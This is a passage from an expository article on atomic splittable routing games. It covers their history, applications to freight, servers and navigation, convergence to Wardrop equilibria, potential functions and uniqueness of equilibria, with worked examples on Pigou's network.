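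The general proof relies on the same pattern: when one user puts more traffic on a link, the other's best reply does not increase its own load there. If A's load on a link rises from one of its turns to the next, B's load there cannot rise at its following turn, so A's cannot fall at the turn after that. Each user's load on a link therefore moves in only one direction. Since it must stay between zero and the user's demand, it converges, and at the limit each user's split is a best reply to the other's.

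The argument does not extend easily to more users, because a third user would respond to the combined load of the other two, whose individual loads may be moving in opposite directions. The model also assumes that each user measures, calculates and adjusts instantly and always finds its exact optimum. Orda and colleagues warned that delays in measuring and adjusting might slow or prevent convergence, and left the question open.

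### Who came first

Cominetti and colleagues write that Orda and colleagues were the first to consider players who can split their traffic, though Orda and colleagues did not claim this themselves. They wrote that routing had received little attention, and discussed two earlier games in which users share parallel queues. In one, from 1991 by Anastasios Economides and John Silvester, two users share two servers. One user is concerned about average delay and the other about the chance that the system will turn its traffic away.

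The other was by Hau Lee and Morris Cohen, who published *Multi-Agent Customer Allocation in a Stochastic Service System* in 1985. Their players are agents who each divide their customers among service centres to keep down waiting times and the number of customers in service. Each service centre, with its queue, corresponds to a link, so this is in effect a splittable game on parallel links. Lee and Cohen proved that an equilibrium exists and gave conditions under which it is unique. They also found that customers generally wait longer on average than they would if one agent directed them all, an early result on the inefficiency of selfish routing. In an earlier doctoral dissertation, *Contributions to the Theory of Spatially Distributed Facility Utilization* (1983), Lee had studied whether agents would gain by exchanging some of their customers, and found that it depends on how they measure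 performance.

Lee and Cohen showed that there is at most one equilibrium in which every agent uses every queue. This establishes uniqueness when the queues are identical, but when they differ, a small user may do best to avoid some of them, as user B avoids the small link in the example above. Orda and colleagues proved uniqueness in this case too, and extended the result from queues to general cost functions. Their main findings for networks of any shape were that several equilibria can exist and that certain conditions rule this out.

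Meanwhile, transport researchers had modelled a finite number of players on a general network. Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte did so in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*, a 1983 working paper published in 1985. Each of their players belongs to an origin-destination pair and faces a demand function at the destination, so it decides both how much to ship and how to route it. They gave conditions for an equilibrium to exist and be unique, and showed that, under suitable assumptions, the total flow tends to a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows. In Patrick Harker's *Multiple Equilibrium Behaviors on Networks* (1988), the travellers of each origin-destination pair either act selfishly, as Wardrop's drivers do, or cooperate. Harker discussed uses in both freight and urban traffic.

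A game in which players also choose how much to ship can be converted into one with fixed demands. Shimkin explains in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* that each user can have an extra link of its own for any traffic the user decides not to send. The cost of that link is the benefit the user gives up by not sending that traffic.

Haurie and Marcotte's title refers to Antoine Cournot, who published a related model in 1838. In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Harks and Timmermans (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games*, showed that competition between such firms over several markets can be turned into an atomic splittable game on parallel links with the same equilibria. Their conversion applies when prices fall linearly with output and production costs are quadratic. A firm that sells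 more in one market lowers the price of everything it sells there, much as a user that sends more traffic over a link delays its own packets.

Harks and Timmermans date the splittable model to Haurie and Marcotte and describe the transport and communication lines of research as "seemingly independent". The references in the 1993 paper support that independence. Orda and colleagues cite work on road traffic by Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow, noting that its users are infinitesimally small, but cite neither Haurie and Marcotte nor Harker. Shimkin, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, cites both in the later survey. Others had therefore already studied large players who split their traffic, but the 1993 paper made such players a subject in communication networking, with assumptions suited to data links and a detailed account of how users of different sizes share those links.

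Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, credit Yannis Korilis and colleagues with introducing the equilibrium ideas of transport research into telecommunications. But the 1993 paper already contrasted its users with the small travellers in that research, and its authors thank Korilis for comments on an earlier version.

The name "atomic splittable" came later than any of these papers. Orda and colleagues wrote of "competitive routing", and Shimkin of the "finite-user" model. In the works that Harks lists, Umang Bhaskar and colleagues used "atomic flow games" in a title in 2009, and by 2011 "atomic splittable" was in the titles of a paper on mergers by Chien-Chung Huang and one on the price of anarchy by Tim Roughgarden and Florian Schoppmann. Researchers have used it regularly since, adding "routing games" when the resources have to be links and "congestion games" when they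 don't.

### Designing networks for selfish users

The first researchers to build on the 1993 paper studied how to design a network for users who would compete over it. Korilis and Orda worked on this with Aurel Lazar, who had earlier studied flow-control games. *Architecting noncooperative networks* (Korilis, Lazar and Orda, 1995) covers two stages at which someone can influence the outcome: when a designer chooses each link's capacity, and when a manager runs the finished network.

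Extra capacity can leave the users of a network worse off, an effect known as Braess's paradox. *Capacity allocation under noncooperative routing* (Korilis, Lazar and Orda, 1997) shows that this cannot happen on parallel links, where the best way to distribute capacity is the same as for a single user. On other networks the danger was practical, because the rapid growth of computer networking called for large upgrades. In *In noncooperative networks avoiding design paradoxes* (1997), Korilis, Lazar and Orda warned that the usual methods for planning capacity ignored competition between users, and they proposed ways to add resources safely.

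The manager routes only part of the traffic and uses it to steer the rest. In Pigou's network, suppose the manager and a single user have half a unit each. If the manager sends all of its traffic by the slow link, the user's best reply is to send everything by link 1, where its marginal cost is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, the same as on the slow link. Link 1 then carries half a unit, which is the social optimum. The manager cannot enforce this optimum if it has only 1/4 and two users have 3/8 each. Even if it stays off link 1, each user sends 1/3 there, so the load is 2/3. Korilis and colleagues found the exact conditions under which a manager can enforce the optimum, and reported that many cases of interest meet them.

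Harks returns to the designer's point of view in 2026. The designer often controls the technology behind the cost functions, such as the order in which a router serves packets, but may not know which routes each player has available. Harks therefore looks for properties of the cost functions alone that guarantee a single, stable equilibrium.

### Freight, servers and navigation

Cominetti and colleagues applied the model to freight. A link in their network can be a sea route from Hong Kong to New York through the Panama Canal, a landing at Atlanta airport or a leased truck from San Francisco to Denver. Freight companies often buy such services from others, and heavy use makes these services slower and more expensive. For example, an airport that becomes popular can raise its landing fees, and some companies will then switch to routes that were previously too expensive.

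The model also has applications in which nothing travels. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, mention companies that balance computing work across servers, with each server treated as a parallel link. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) uses links to represent time slots, so a user can spread its tasks over the day to avoid busy hours. Harks also lists facility location, in which firms decide where to open and customers then choose among the open sites, some of which may be crowded. The model also suits overlay networks, whose operators direct packets through their own relay points on top of the public Internet, because a large operator can affect the delays of its own packets.

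Navigation services have led researchers to apply the model to road traffic, where it had been natural to assume, as Wardrop did, that each driver has a negligible effect on congestion. Klimm and Warode, in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, expected navigation systems such as Waze and TomTom, ride-sharing platforms such as Lyft and Uber, and eventually self-driving cars to leave a few competing companies in control of much of the traffic. Adamik and Sering assume that this would benefit the public as well as the companies, because a company that coordinates its users can shorten their trips and might shorten everyone else's. In some networks, however, grouping travellers under one controller raises travel costs.

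A company that gives directions also has less control than a freight company, because its users can ignore the advice. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) adds this limit to the model. Each platform serves a fixed group of drivers, sends each one a private recommendation and tries to minimise the group's expected total travel cost. Drivers follow the advice unless they expect another route to save them more than some tolerance $\epsilon$. Without this condition, each platform would be much like an atomic player.

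In Pigou's network, the condition can greatly affect the outcome. Suppose that one platform serves all the traffic. It would like to send half of the drivers by the slow link, which is the social optimum, but each of them could then save 1/2 by switching. If drivers accept a loss of at most 0.1, the platform can send only a tenth of them by the slow link, and the social cost is 0.91. If they accept no loss, everyone takes link 1, as in the Wardrop equilibrium.

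## In what sense nonatomic games are a special case

A platform whose drivers accept no loss can only route them according to Wardrop's equilibrium. A player with very little traffic also seems to route it almost that way, because the term $x_{i,e}\,c_e'(x_e)$ in its marginal cost is close to zero. In this sense, the nonatomic game resembles a special case of the atomic splittable game in which the players have size zero.

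Nonatomic games are a limiting case of atomic splittable games, reached as the number of players grows and each player's share of the demand becomes negligible. They are also a special case of a larger model that allows negligible travellers alongside large players. No game with finitely many players is itself nonatomic, because if $n$ players share the demand, at least one controls at least $1/n$ of it. One can also build atomic players from Wardrop's travellers by sorting them into groups.

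### Pigou's network with n equal players

Let $n$ players have $1/n$ units of traffic each in Pigou's network, where link 1 costs as much as its load and link 2 always costs 1. If each player puts $y$ units on link 1, the load there is $ny$ and each player's marginal cost is $ny + y$. A player who uses both links needs the same marginal cost on both, so $ny + y = 1$ and $y = 1/(n+1)$. This is less than $1/n$, so every player does have some traffic left over for link 2. Link 1 then carries $n/(n+1)$, and the social cost is

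$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n+1} = 1 - \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

| Players | Load on link 1 | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 13/16 ≈ 0.813 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 0.990 |
| Negligible travellers | 1 | 1 |

A single player achieves the social optimum, and each additional player brings the outcome closer to the Wardrop equilibrium without ever reaching it. With 100 players, each still sends about one percent of its traffic over the slow link, which a negligible traveller would never use. Both the load and the social cost differ from their values at the Wardrop equilibrium by roughly $1/n$.

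### Shrinking every player

Haurie and Marcotte proved the first limit theorem of this kind in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*. They replaced the players on each origin-destination pair with $n$ identical copies and let $n$ grow. This covers only one way for players to become small, since the copies are all alike and shrink together. Much later, in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020), Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues observed that the question of whether nonatomic games are limits of atomic ones had been formally settled only in special cases, mainly this one.

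Haurie and Marcotte's method was to write both equilibria as variational inequalities and compare them. With fixed demands the comparison takes a few lines, and the players need not be equal. Let $x$ be an equilibrium of the atomic game and $w$ a Wardrop equilibrium for the same demands. Divide the Wardrop traffic between any two points among the players there in proportion to their demands, which gives player $i$ the load $w_{i,e}$ on link $e$. This is a feasible split, so the players' inequality says that

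$$\sum_e c_e(x_e)(w_e - x_e) + \sum_e c_e'(x_e)\sum_i x_{i,e}(w_{i,e} - x_{i,e}) \ge 0.$$

Wardrop's inequality, with $x$ as the alternative flow, says that $\sum_e c_e(w_e)(x_e - w_e) \ge 0$. Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$\sum_e \bigl(c_e(x_e) - c_e(w_e)\bigr)(x_e - w_e) \;\le\; \sum_e c_e'(x_e)\sum_i x_{i,e}(w_{i,e} - x_{i,e}).$$

The product $x_{i,e}(w_{i,e} - x_{i,e})$ is largest when $x_{i,e}$ is half of $w_{i,e}$, and it then equals $w_{i,e}^2/4$. If no player's demand exceeds $\delta$, then $w_{i,e} \le \delta$, and the sum over players is at most $\delta w_e/4$. The right-hand side is therefore at most

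$$\frac{\delta}{4}\sum_e c_e'(x_e)\,w_e.$$

As the largest demand $\delta$ shrinks to zero with the total demand fixed, the right-hand side tends to zero, provided the slopes stay bounded. Each term on the left is nonnegative because costs never fall with load, so each term also tends to zero. The cost of each link therefore approaches its Wardrop value, and so does the load on each link whose cost strictly increases with load.

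In Pigou's network with $n$ equal players, the left-hand side is $1/(n+1)^2$ and the bound is $1/(4n)$. They are equal for one player. For 100 players, the bound implies that the load on link 1 is within 0.05 of its Wardrop equilibrium value, and the actual difference is less than 0.01.

Paulin Jacquot and Cheng Wan worked out an explicit rate for parallel links in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*. They start from a continuum of travellers who may differ in how they are able to divide their traffic, and let each atomic player stand for a class of similar travellers. Suppose that all slopes lie between $c_0 > 0$ and $C$, and that $M$ bounds the size of any one traveller's split. If the travellers in each class are alike, the squared distance between the total loads in the two equilibria is at most

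$$\frac{2C(M+1)^2}{c_0}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the largest player's share of the travellers. If they are not alike, the bound has a further term for the differences among them. To halve the guaranteed distance, the largest player has to become four times smaller.

The bound can be loose. When 100 equal players share one unit of traffic between links that cost $x$ and $1 + x$, it guarantees that the link loads are within about 0.28 of the Wardrop equilibrium loads, but the actual distance is 0.007. The bound also doesn't apply to Pigou's network, because the cost of the second link has slope zero, although the limit still holds there.

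Jacquot and Wan used the result in the opposite direction from the claim under test, to approximate a nonatomic game with an atomic one. If every traveller in a continuum is different, finding the Wardrop equilibrium means solving a variational inequality with infinitely many unknowns. An atomic game with enough players has finitely many unknowns, and its equilibrium is a good approximation. *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types* (2019) instead uses approximating games that are nonatomic with finitely many types of traveller, and it also allows limits on the total loads.

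Players who cannot split their traffic also approach Wardrop's equilibrium as their number grows, so this convergence is not specific to splittable games. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues illustrate this with $n$ players who each send $d/n$ units over one of two identical links. If each player chooses a link by tossing a coin, the load on a link is $d/n$ times the number of players who choose it. This load is random for every finite $n$, with a standard deviation of $d/(2\sqrt{n})$, and converges to Wardrop's value of $d/2$ only in the limit. If the players can split their traffic, they put exactly $d/2$ on each link for every $n$.

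For unsplittable players, the limit also depends on how the players become negligible. Suppose each of $n$ players keeps a full unit of traffic but is on the road only with probability $d/n$. As $n$ grows, the load on each link tends to a Poisson random variable, the usual model for a count of rare independent events, rather than to a fixed number. The average loads form a Wardrop equilibrium of a nonatomic game with adjusted costs. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues think this limit is closer to real roads, and show that traffic counts from Dublin vary from one Thursday to the next much as a Poisson variable would.

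### When a finite number of players is enough

In some networks, finitely many players produce exactly the Wardrop loads. Suppose that all players have the same origin and destination and that every link costs $r_e x_e^b$, with the same power $b$ throughout. Let each player take the same share $s_i$ of the Wardrop load on every link. Because $x_e\,c_e'(x_e) = b\,c_e(x_e)$, player $i$'s marginal cost is

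$$c_e(x_e) + s_i x_e\,c_e'(x_e) = (1 + b s_i)\,c_e(x_e).$$

Multiplying the cost of every link by the same factor does not change which routes have the lowest cost, so the Wardrop loads are an equilibrium for the atomic players, however unequal the players are. These loads are also the social optimum, which is the case of a single player with $s_i = 1$. Cominetti and colleagues, in their work on freight, credit this result to Eitan Altman and others. It holds only if links have zero cost when empty, so it does not apply to most roads.

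Altman and Touati (2015), in *Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior*, describe two computing centres that each receive jobs and can process them or forward them to the other centre. They recall earlier work in which players could split their jobs, where the equilibrium was inefficient with few players but fully efficient once their number passed a threshold.

A simple version shows where such a threshold comes from. Each centre receives one unit of jobs, and a job's delay equals the load of the centre that processes it, plus 1/4 if it was forwarded. Negligible users would never forward anything, because both centres are equally busy. But if one player controls all the jobs at each centre, it forwards 3/8 of them, because this speeds up the jobs it keeps and it ignores the delay it causes the other player's jobs. With $n$ equal players at each centre, keeping all jobs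 at home is an equilibrium when $1/n$, the delay a player's extra job adds to its own other jobs, is at most the 1/4 added by forwarding, so four players at each centre are enough to reproduce the nonatomic outcome.

### Large players and small travellers together

A mixed game has both atomic players and a continuum of negligible travellers on the same network. Harker's model of 1988 was an early example. Wan puts both kinds of traffic on the same parallel links. At equilibrium, the negligible travellers use only links with the lowest cost $c_e(x_e)$, and each atomic player uses only links with its own lowest marginal cost. Written as a variational inequality, this is

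$$\sum_e c_e(x_e)(y_{0,e} - x_{0,e}) + \sum_i \sum_e \mu_{i,e}(x)(y_{i,e} - x_{i,e}) \ge 0$$

for all feasible alternatives $y$, where $x_{0,e}$ is the load of the negligible travellers on link $e$.

This model includes nonatomic games and atomic splittable games as exact special cases. If there are no atomic players, the second sum disappears and Wardrop's inequality remains. If there are no negligible travellers, the first sum disappears and the game is atomic splittable.

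In Pigou's network, suppose one player controls $T$ units and negligible travellers make up the remaining $1 - T$. The negligible travellers all take link 1. If the player puts $a$ units there, its marginal cost is $(1 - T + a) + a$, which equals 1 when $a = T/2$. The player therefore splits its traffic evenly between the links for any $T$, and the load on link 1 is $1 - T/2$. Each negligible traveller has a cost of $1 - T/2$, and the player has an average cost of $1 - T/4$ per unit.

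For $T = 1/2$ the load on link 1 is 3/4, the same as with three equal players, so the social cost is also the same, 13/16. The total loads therefore do not determine how control of the traffic is divided among players. The average cost per unit of traffic is 0.75 for the negligible travellers and 0.875 for the large player, whereas it would be 0.8125 for each of three equal players.

Wan's ordering by size on parallel links extends to the negligible travellers: their cost is never higher than any atomic player's average cost per unit, and every atomic player uses every link that they use. An atomic player can also leave the total loads the same as in the Wardrop equilibrium. In one of Wan's examples, the two links cost $x + 10$ and $10x + 1$, and negligible travellers alone would put 1/11 of a unit on the first link and 10/11 on the second. A player with at most a tenth of the traffic splits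 its share so that $x_{i,e}\,c_e'(x_e)$ is the same on both links, which puts ten times as much on the first link as on the second. The other travellers then bring the links up to the Wardrop loads. At one tenth, the player carries all the traffic on the first link. If it grows further, no negligible travellers remain on that link to offset its choice, and the loads begin to change. Pigou's network has no such range, because in the Wardrop equilibrium link 2 is empty and costs the same as link 1, so even a very small player gains by using it.

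Mixed games are also limits of atomic ones. Wan keeps a few players at fixed sizes and lets the size of the largest remaining player tend to zero. The equilibria converge to that of the mixed game with the same fixed players, and the average cost of each shrinking player tends to the cost of a negligible traveller. Unlike the copies in Haurie and Marcotte's theorem, the shrinking players can differ in size, though Wan's result covers only parallel links. In Pigou's network, the load on link 1 can equal its limiting value while the small players still have positive size. If one player has half a unit and two others have a quarter each, the two small players send everything by link 1, where their marginal cost is $3/4 + 1/4 = 1$. The load on link 1 is 3/4, as in the mixed game with $T = 1/2$.

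Shimkin describes a way to put a crowd of negligible travellers into a game with finitely many players and no limit at all. The crowd becomes a single player with a specially chosen cost. If $y$ is the crowd's load on a link and $r$ is everyone else's, the cost

$$\int_0^{y} c_e(r + z)\,dz$$

does the job, since its derivative is the plain cost $c_e(r + y)$. A player who minimises the sum of these integrals puts traffic exactly where the negligible travellers would go. For a crowd alone on the network, the sum is Beckmann's function.

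This containment is exact, but the integral is not the crowd's travel cost, which is $y\,c_e(r + y)$. It is also not quite one of the "type A" costs of Orda and colleagues, because the crowd's marginal cost depends only on the total load, not separately on the crowd's own load. Shimkin notes that the costs for such crowds meet somewhat weaker conditions than those for ordinary players, but that the known uniqueness results can still be extended to them.

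### Players as groups of travellers

Wan instead starts with a continuum of travellers and forms the atomic players from them as coalitions. A coalition is a group whose coordinator assigns each member a route to minimise the group's total cost. An atomic player solves the same problem when it splits its demand. In *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Klimm and Warode likewise describe the atomic splittable game as a coalitional version of Wardrop's model.

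On this reading, the two games have the same roads and travellers and differ only in who decides for whom. The result is the Wardrop equilibrium if everyone decides alone and the social optimum if everyone belongs to one group. In the Pigou table, the outcome moves from the social optimum toward the Wardrop equilibrium as the population divides into a growing number of equal groups. The nonatomic game is the special case in which nobody has formed a group, and the atomic game adds groups to Wardrop's model.

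The groups have to be fixed from outside, because their members may not want to stay. In the mixed game on Pigou's network, members of a group of size $T$ have an average travel time of $1 - T/4$, while an outsider's is $1 - T/2$. One member is too small to affect the loads, so a member who leaves and takes link 1 saves $T/4$ on average, and one who had been assigned to link 2 saves $T/2$. Obedience conditions address this problem for navigation services. Cominetti and colleagues argue that if such a service assigns its routes at random, each user's expected travel time improves, because any one user is unlikely to get a bad route. This doesn't help a driver who has already been assigned one.

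### Equal players and altered costs

If $n$ players have equal demands and a common origin and destination, a change of cost functions is enough to turn their game into a nonatomic one. Shimkin reports that such a game has a single equilibrium on any network, and that all the players split their traffic identically in it. Each of them therefore has $x_e/n$ on link $e$, and the marginal cost

$$\hat c_e(x_e) = c_e(x_e) + \frac{x_e}{n}\,c_e'(x_e).$$

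When $n$ equal players each send $x_e/n$ over link $e$, each player's marginal cost on that link is $\hat c_e(x_e) = c_e(x_e) + (x_e/n)\,c_e'(x_e)$, which depends only on the total load $x_e$. At equilibrium, the routes in use have the lowest sum of $\hat c_e$. This is Wardrop's condition for negligible travellers who face the cost $\hat c_e$, or equivalently, who pay a toll of $(x_e/n)\,c_e'(x_e)$ on top of the original cost. If $c_e(x) = qx + r$, then $\hat c_e(x) = q(1 + 1/n)x + r$, so ten equal players produce the same loads as negligible travellers on links whose costs rise 10 percent more steeply.

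Since the equilibrium is a Wardrop equilibrium, it minimises Beckmann's function for the altered costs. Integration by parts gives

$$\int_0^{x_e} \hat c_e(z)\,dz = \int_0^{x_e} c_e(z)\,dz + \frac1n\left(x_e\,c_e(x_e) - \int_0^{x_e} c_e(z)\,dz\right).$$

Multiplying by $n$, which does not move the minimum, and adding up the links gives

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_e \left( x_e\,c_e(x_e) + (n-1)\int_0^{x_e} c_e(z)\,dz \right).$$

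Cominetti and colleagues found this function, which is the social cost plus $n - 1$ times the original Beckmann function. A single player minimises only the social cost, and as the number of players grows, the Beckmann part outweighs it. In Pigou's network, $\Psi = x^2 + (1 - x) + (n-1)(x^2/2 + 1 - x)$, with slope $(n+1)x - n$, which is zero at $x = n/(n+1)$, as before.

Cominetti and colleagues also use $\Psi$ to prove that the social cost never falls when the same demand is divided among more equal players, on any network with a common origin and destination. Write $S$ for the social cost and $\Phi$ for Beckmann's function, and let $x$ be the equilibrium loads with $n$ players and $y$ those with a smaller number $m$. Each minimises its own version of $\Psi$, so

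$$S(x) + (n-1)\Phi(x) \le S(y) + (n-1)\Phi(y), \qquad S(y) + (m-1)\Phi(y) \le S(x) + (m-1)\Phi(x).$$

Adding these gives $(n-m)\Phi(x) \le (n-m)\Phi(y)$, so $\Phi(x) \le \Phi(y)$. The second inequality then gives $S(y) \le S(x)$.

Total loads can follow the same formula even when the players have unequal demands. If every player uses the same links, their marginal costs on a link add up to $n\,c_e(x_e) + x_e\,c_e'(x_e)$, which equals $n\,\hat c_e(x_e)$ and doesn't depend on how the demand is divided among them. For example, two players with demands of 0.6 and 0.4 in Pigou's network each put 1/3 on link 1, so the load there is 2/3 and the social cost is 7/9, just as for two equal players.

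### What altered costs cannot reproduce

The larger of those two players has a cost of 22/27 per unit, about 0.81, and the smaller one 13/18, about 0.72, although both travel between the same two points on the same links. In a nonatomic game with common cost functions, all travellers with the same endpoints have the same cost at equilibrium. Altering the cost functions does not reproduce the difference between the players, because the altered game determines only how much traffic takes each link. It does not group travellers by company, so it cannot specify that more of one company's freight than another's takes the slow link.

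Total loads escape the formula as well, once the smaller player stops using some of the links. If the two players in Pigou's network have demands of $1 - b$ and $b$, where $b$ is at most 1/2, the load on link 1 is

$$\begin{cases} (1 + b)/2 & \text{if } b \le 1/3,\\ 2/3 & \text{if } b \ge 1/3. \end{cases}$$

With total demand fixed at 1, the equilibrium load on the link is 1/2 when one player controls all the demand, 5/8 in the earlier example with demands of 3/4 and 1/4, and 2/3 when the players have equal demands. A nonatomic game with given, strictly increasing costs has only one set of equilibrium link loads for a given total demand, so no single choice of altered costs can produce all three loads.

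Charging the travellers of group $i$ a fixed toll of $x_{i,e}\,c_e'(x_e)$ on each edge $e$ would still match any one equilibrium. But setting the tolls requires knowing that equilibrium, each group needs its own tolls, and they must be recalculated whenever a demand changes. With equal players, the same altered cost function works for every level of demand.

### Why a potential usually fails to exist

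A potential function has to change by exactly as much as the deviating player's cost, and $\Psi$ does not do this even for equal players. If one of them adds a little traffic to link $e$, $\Psi/n$ rises at the rate $c_e(x_e) + (x_e/n)\,c_e'(x_e)$, while the player's cost rises at the rate $c_e(x_e) + x_{i,e}\,c_e'(x_e)$. These rates are equal only when the player has $1/n$ of the link's load. Cominetti and colleagues conclude that the game with equal players is a potential game, but this is true only in the looser sense that minimizing $\Psi$ gives the equilibrium.

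A derivative test shows whether any other function could work. If a potential existed, its slope in the direction of player $i$'s load on a link would be player $i$'s marginal cost there, $c_e(x_e) + x_{i,e}\,c_e'(x_e)$, and likewise for player $j$. The order in which one takes two derivatives of a smooth function does not matter. Differentiating $i$'s marginal cost by $j$'s load would therefore have to give the same result as differentiating $j$'s marginal cost by $i$'s load. The results are

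$$c_e'(x_e) + x_{i,e}\,c_e''(x_e) \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_e'(x_e) + x_{j,e}\,c_e''(x_e).$$

The cross derivatives of the marginal costs of players $i$ and $j$ differ by $(x_{i,e} - x_{j,e})\,c_e''(x_e)$, so they are unequal wherever the cost function is curved and the two players have different loads. Players of different sizes normally have different loads, and players of equal size can too, away from the equilibrium. For negligible travellers the marginal cost is just $c_e(x_e)$ and both derivatives are $c_e'(x_e)$, which is why Beckmann's function exists.

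A player with a fixed demand can add traffic to one link only by taking it off another, so the test should compare shifts between routes rather than single links. The differences could cancel in that comparison, but in general they do not.

A sequence of moves that ends where it began shows the failure. Suppose that link 1 has cost $x^2$ and link 2 has constant cost 1. Player A has one unit and player B has half a unit. Both start on link 2, and they take turns moving.

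| Move | Mover's cost before | Mover's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves to link 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B moves to link 1 | 0.5 | 1.125 | +0.625 |
| A moves back to link 2 | 2.25 | 1 | −1.25 |
| B moves back to link 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | +0.375 |

All players are back where they started, but the changes add up to −0.25. A potential would have to be 0.25 lower than it was at the same point, which is impossible. The changes would be the same if B also had one unit and moved only half of it each time, so the example does not depend on B being smaller.

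### The potential for straight-line costs

If link 1 cost $x$ instead of $x^2$, the four changes would be 0, +0.25, −0.5 and +0.25, which add up to zero. When a link's cost is a straight line, $c_e(x) = q_e x + r_e$, its second derivative is zero and both cross-derivatives equal $q_e$ whatever the players' loads. A potential then exists on any network, for players of any sizes and with any endpoints. To find it, look for a function whose derivative with respect to $x_{i,e}$ is player $i$'s marginal cost, $q_e x_e + r_e + q_e x_{i,e}$. The term $q_e x_e^2/2$ supplies $q_e x_e$, the term $r_e x_e$ supplies $r_e$, and $q_e x_{i,e}^2/2$ supplies $q_e x_{i,e}$. Adding them up gives

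$$\sum_e \left( \frac{q_e}{2}\Bigl(x_e^2 + \sum_i x_{i,e}^2\Bigr) + r_e x_e \right).$$

This is a potential in the full sense, and Cominetti and colleagues show that its minimum is a Nash equilibrium. In the example with demands of 3/4 and 1/4, the minimum is at the link 1 loads found earlier, 3/8 and 1/4.

The potential differs from Beckmann's function only in the term with the sum of the squares of the players' loads, which measures how concentrated the traffic on each link is. If one player controls all the traffic, the sum is $x_e^2$ and the potential is the social cost. If $n$ players have equal loads on each link, the sum is $x_e^2/n$ and the potential is $\Psi/n$. If no player controls more than $\delta$, the sum is at most $\delta x_e$, so it goes to zero as $\delta$ does, and the potential becomes Beckmann's function.

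Mixed games with straight-line costs have a potential too, which Cominetti and colleagues obtain by letting the sum of squares run over the atomic players only. In Pigou's network with one player of size $T$, who has $a$ units on link 1, it is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(x^2 + a^2\bigr) + (1 - x).$$

With all the negligible travellers on link 1, $x = 1 - T + a$, and the slope in $a$ is $x + a - 1$. This is zero at $a = T/2$, the player's choice in the mixed game above.

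Affine costs do not guarantee a potential of this kind if they differ between players. Suppose that player $i$ pays $q_{i,e} x_e + r_{i,e}$ per unit on link $e$, perhaps because its goods are more urgent than other players'. The derivative of $i$'s marginal cost with respect to $j$'s load is then $q_{i,e}$, and the derivative of $j$'s marginal cost with respect to $i$'s load is $q_{j,e}$. These must be equal for such a potential to exist, so the players' slopes cannot differ. Their fixed charges $r_{i,e}$ can differ, since the term $r_e x_e$ in the potential becomes $\sum_i r_{i,e} x_{i,e}$.

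## When the equilibrium is unique

When every link's cost is a straight-line function that rises with its load, the game has only one equilibrium. Its potential is strictly convex in the players' loads, so it has only one minimum, and every equilibrium is a minimum. This argument doesn't apply to most games with curved cost functions, because they have no potential. In a nonatomic game, Beckmann's function always exists, and it determines the delay on every link when costs are increasing and common to all players. An atomic splittable game with the same cost functions may have several equilibria, with different delays and different costs for the players. The model then doesn't give a single prediction, and a manager who wants to steer the players with tolls has to find tolls that work at several equilibria at once, which Shimkin considers much harder.

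### Parallel links and equal players

In 1993, Orda and colleagues proved that the equilibrium on parallel links is unique for their type-A costs. The theorem relies on one property of these costs, that a player's marginal cost on a link rises strictly with both the player's own load and the total load on that link.

The proof compares two supposed equilibria $x$ and $y$. Let $m_i(x)$ be player $i$'s lowest marginal cost at $x$, which is its marginal cost on every link it uses. Suppose that some links carry more total traffic at $y$ than at $x$, and call them the busier links. Take a player whose lowest marginal cost is no higher at $y$ than at $x$. If it had more traffic on a busier link $e$ at $y$, both its own load and the total load there would be higher, so

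$$m_i(y) = \mu_{i,e}(y) > \mu_{i,e}(x) \ge m_i(x),$$

which contradicts the assumption about this player. It therefore has no more traffic on any busier link. Now take a player whose lowest marginal cost is higher at $y$. By the same reasoning in reverse, it has at least as much traffic at $y$ on every link that is not busier, and since its demand is fixed, it has no more on the busier links taken together. So no player has more traffic on the busier links at $y$, and they cannot be busier after all. Once the total loads agree, a player's marginal cost on each link depends only on its own load there, and only one split of its demand satisfies the equilibrium condition.

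Orda and colleagues also proved the result, mentioned above, that equal players with common endpoints and cost functions have a single equilibrium on any network. The main step is to show that they all split their traffic identically. If players $i$ and $j$ did not, the differences between their loads would contain a cycle. Going round it, $i$ has more traffic than $j$ on the links that the walk follows in their own direction (call them $F$) and less on the links that it follows backwards (call them $B$). Both players face the same total loads, so $i$ has the higher marginal cost on $F$ and the lower one on $B$. But $i$ has traffic on $F$ and gains nothing by shifting it to $B$, while $j$ has traffic on $B$ and gains nothing by shifting it to $F$. Therefore

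$$\sum_F \mu_i \le \sum_B \mu_i < \sum_B \mu_j \le \sum_F \mu_j < \sum_F \mu_i,$$

which is impossible. Players who split identically behave like negligible travellers with altered costs, as shown above, and a Wardrop equilibrium has unique loads.

A third result from 1993 extends Lee and Cohen's theorem on parallel queues to networks of any shape, for players with the same origin and destination. For any set of links, at most one equilibrium has every player using exactly those links. The total loads again solve a convex optimization problem, because the sum of the players' marginal costs depends only on the total load.

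### Costs that differ between players

The same 1993 paper gives a game with two equilibria. Two users each send 40 units from node 1 to node 4 of a four-node network with a link between every pair of nodes. Their loads on the three links that leave node 1 are as follows.

| | To node 2 | To node 3 | Straight to node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1, first equilibrium | 22 | 10 | 8 |
| User 1, second equilibrium | 20 | 18 | 2 |
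| User 2, first equilibrium | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| User 2, second equilibrium | 23 | 5 | 12 |

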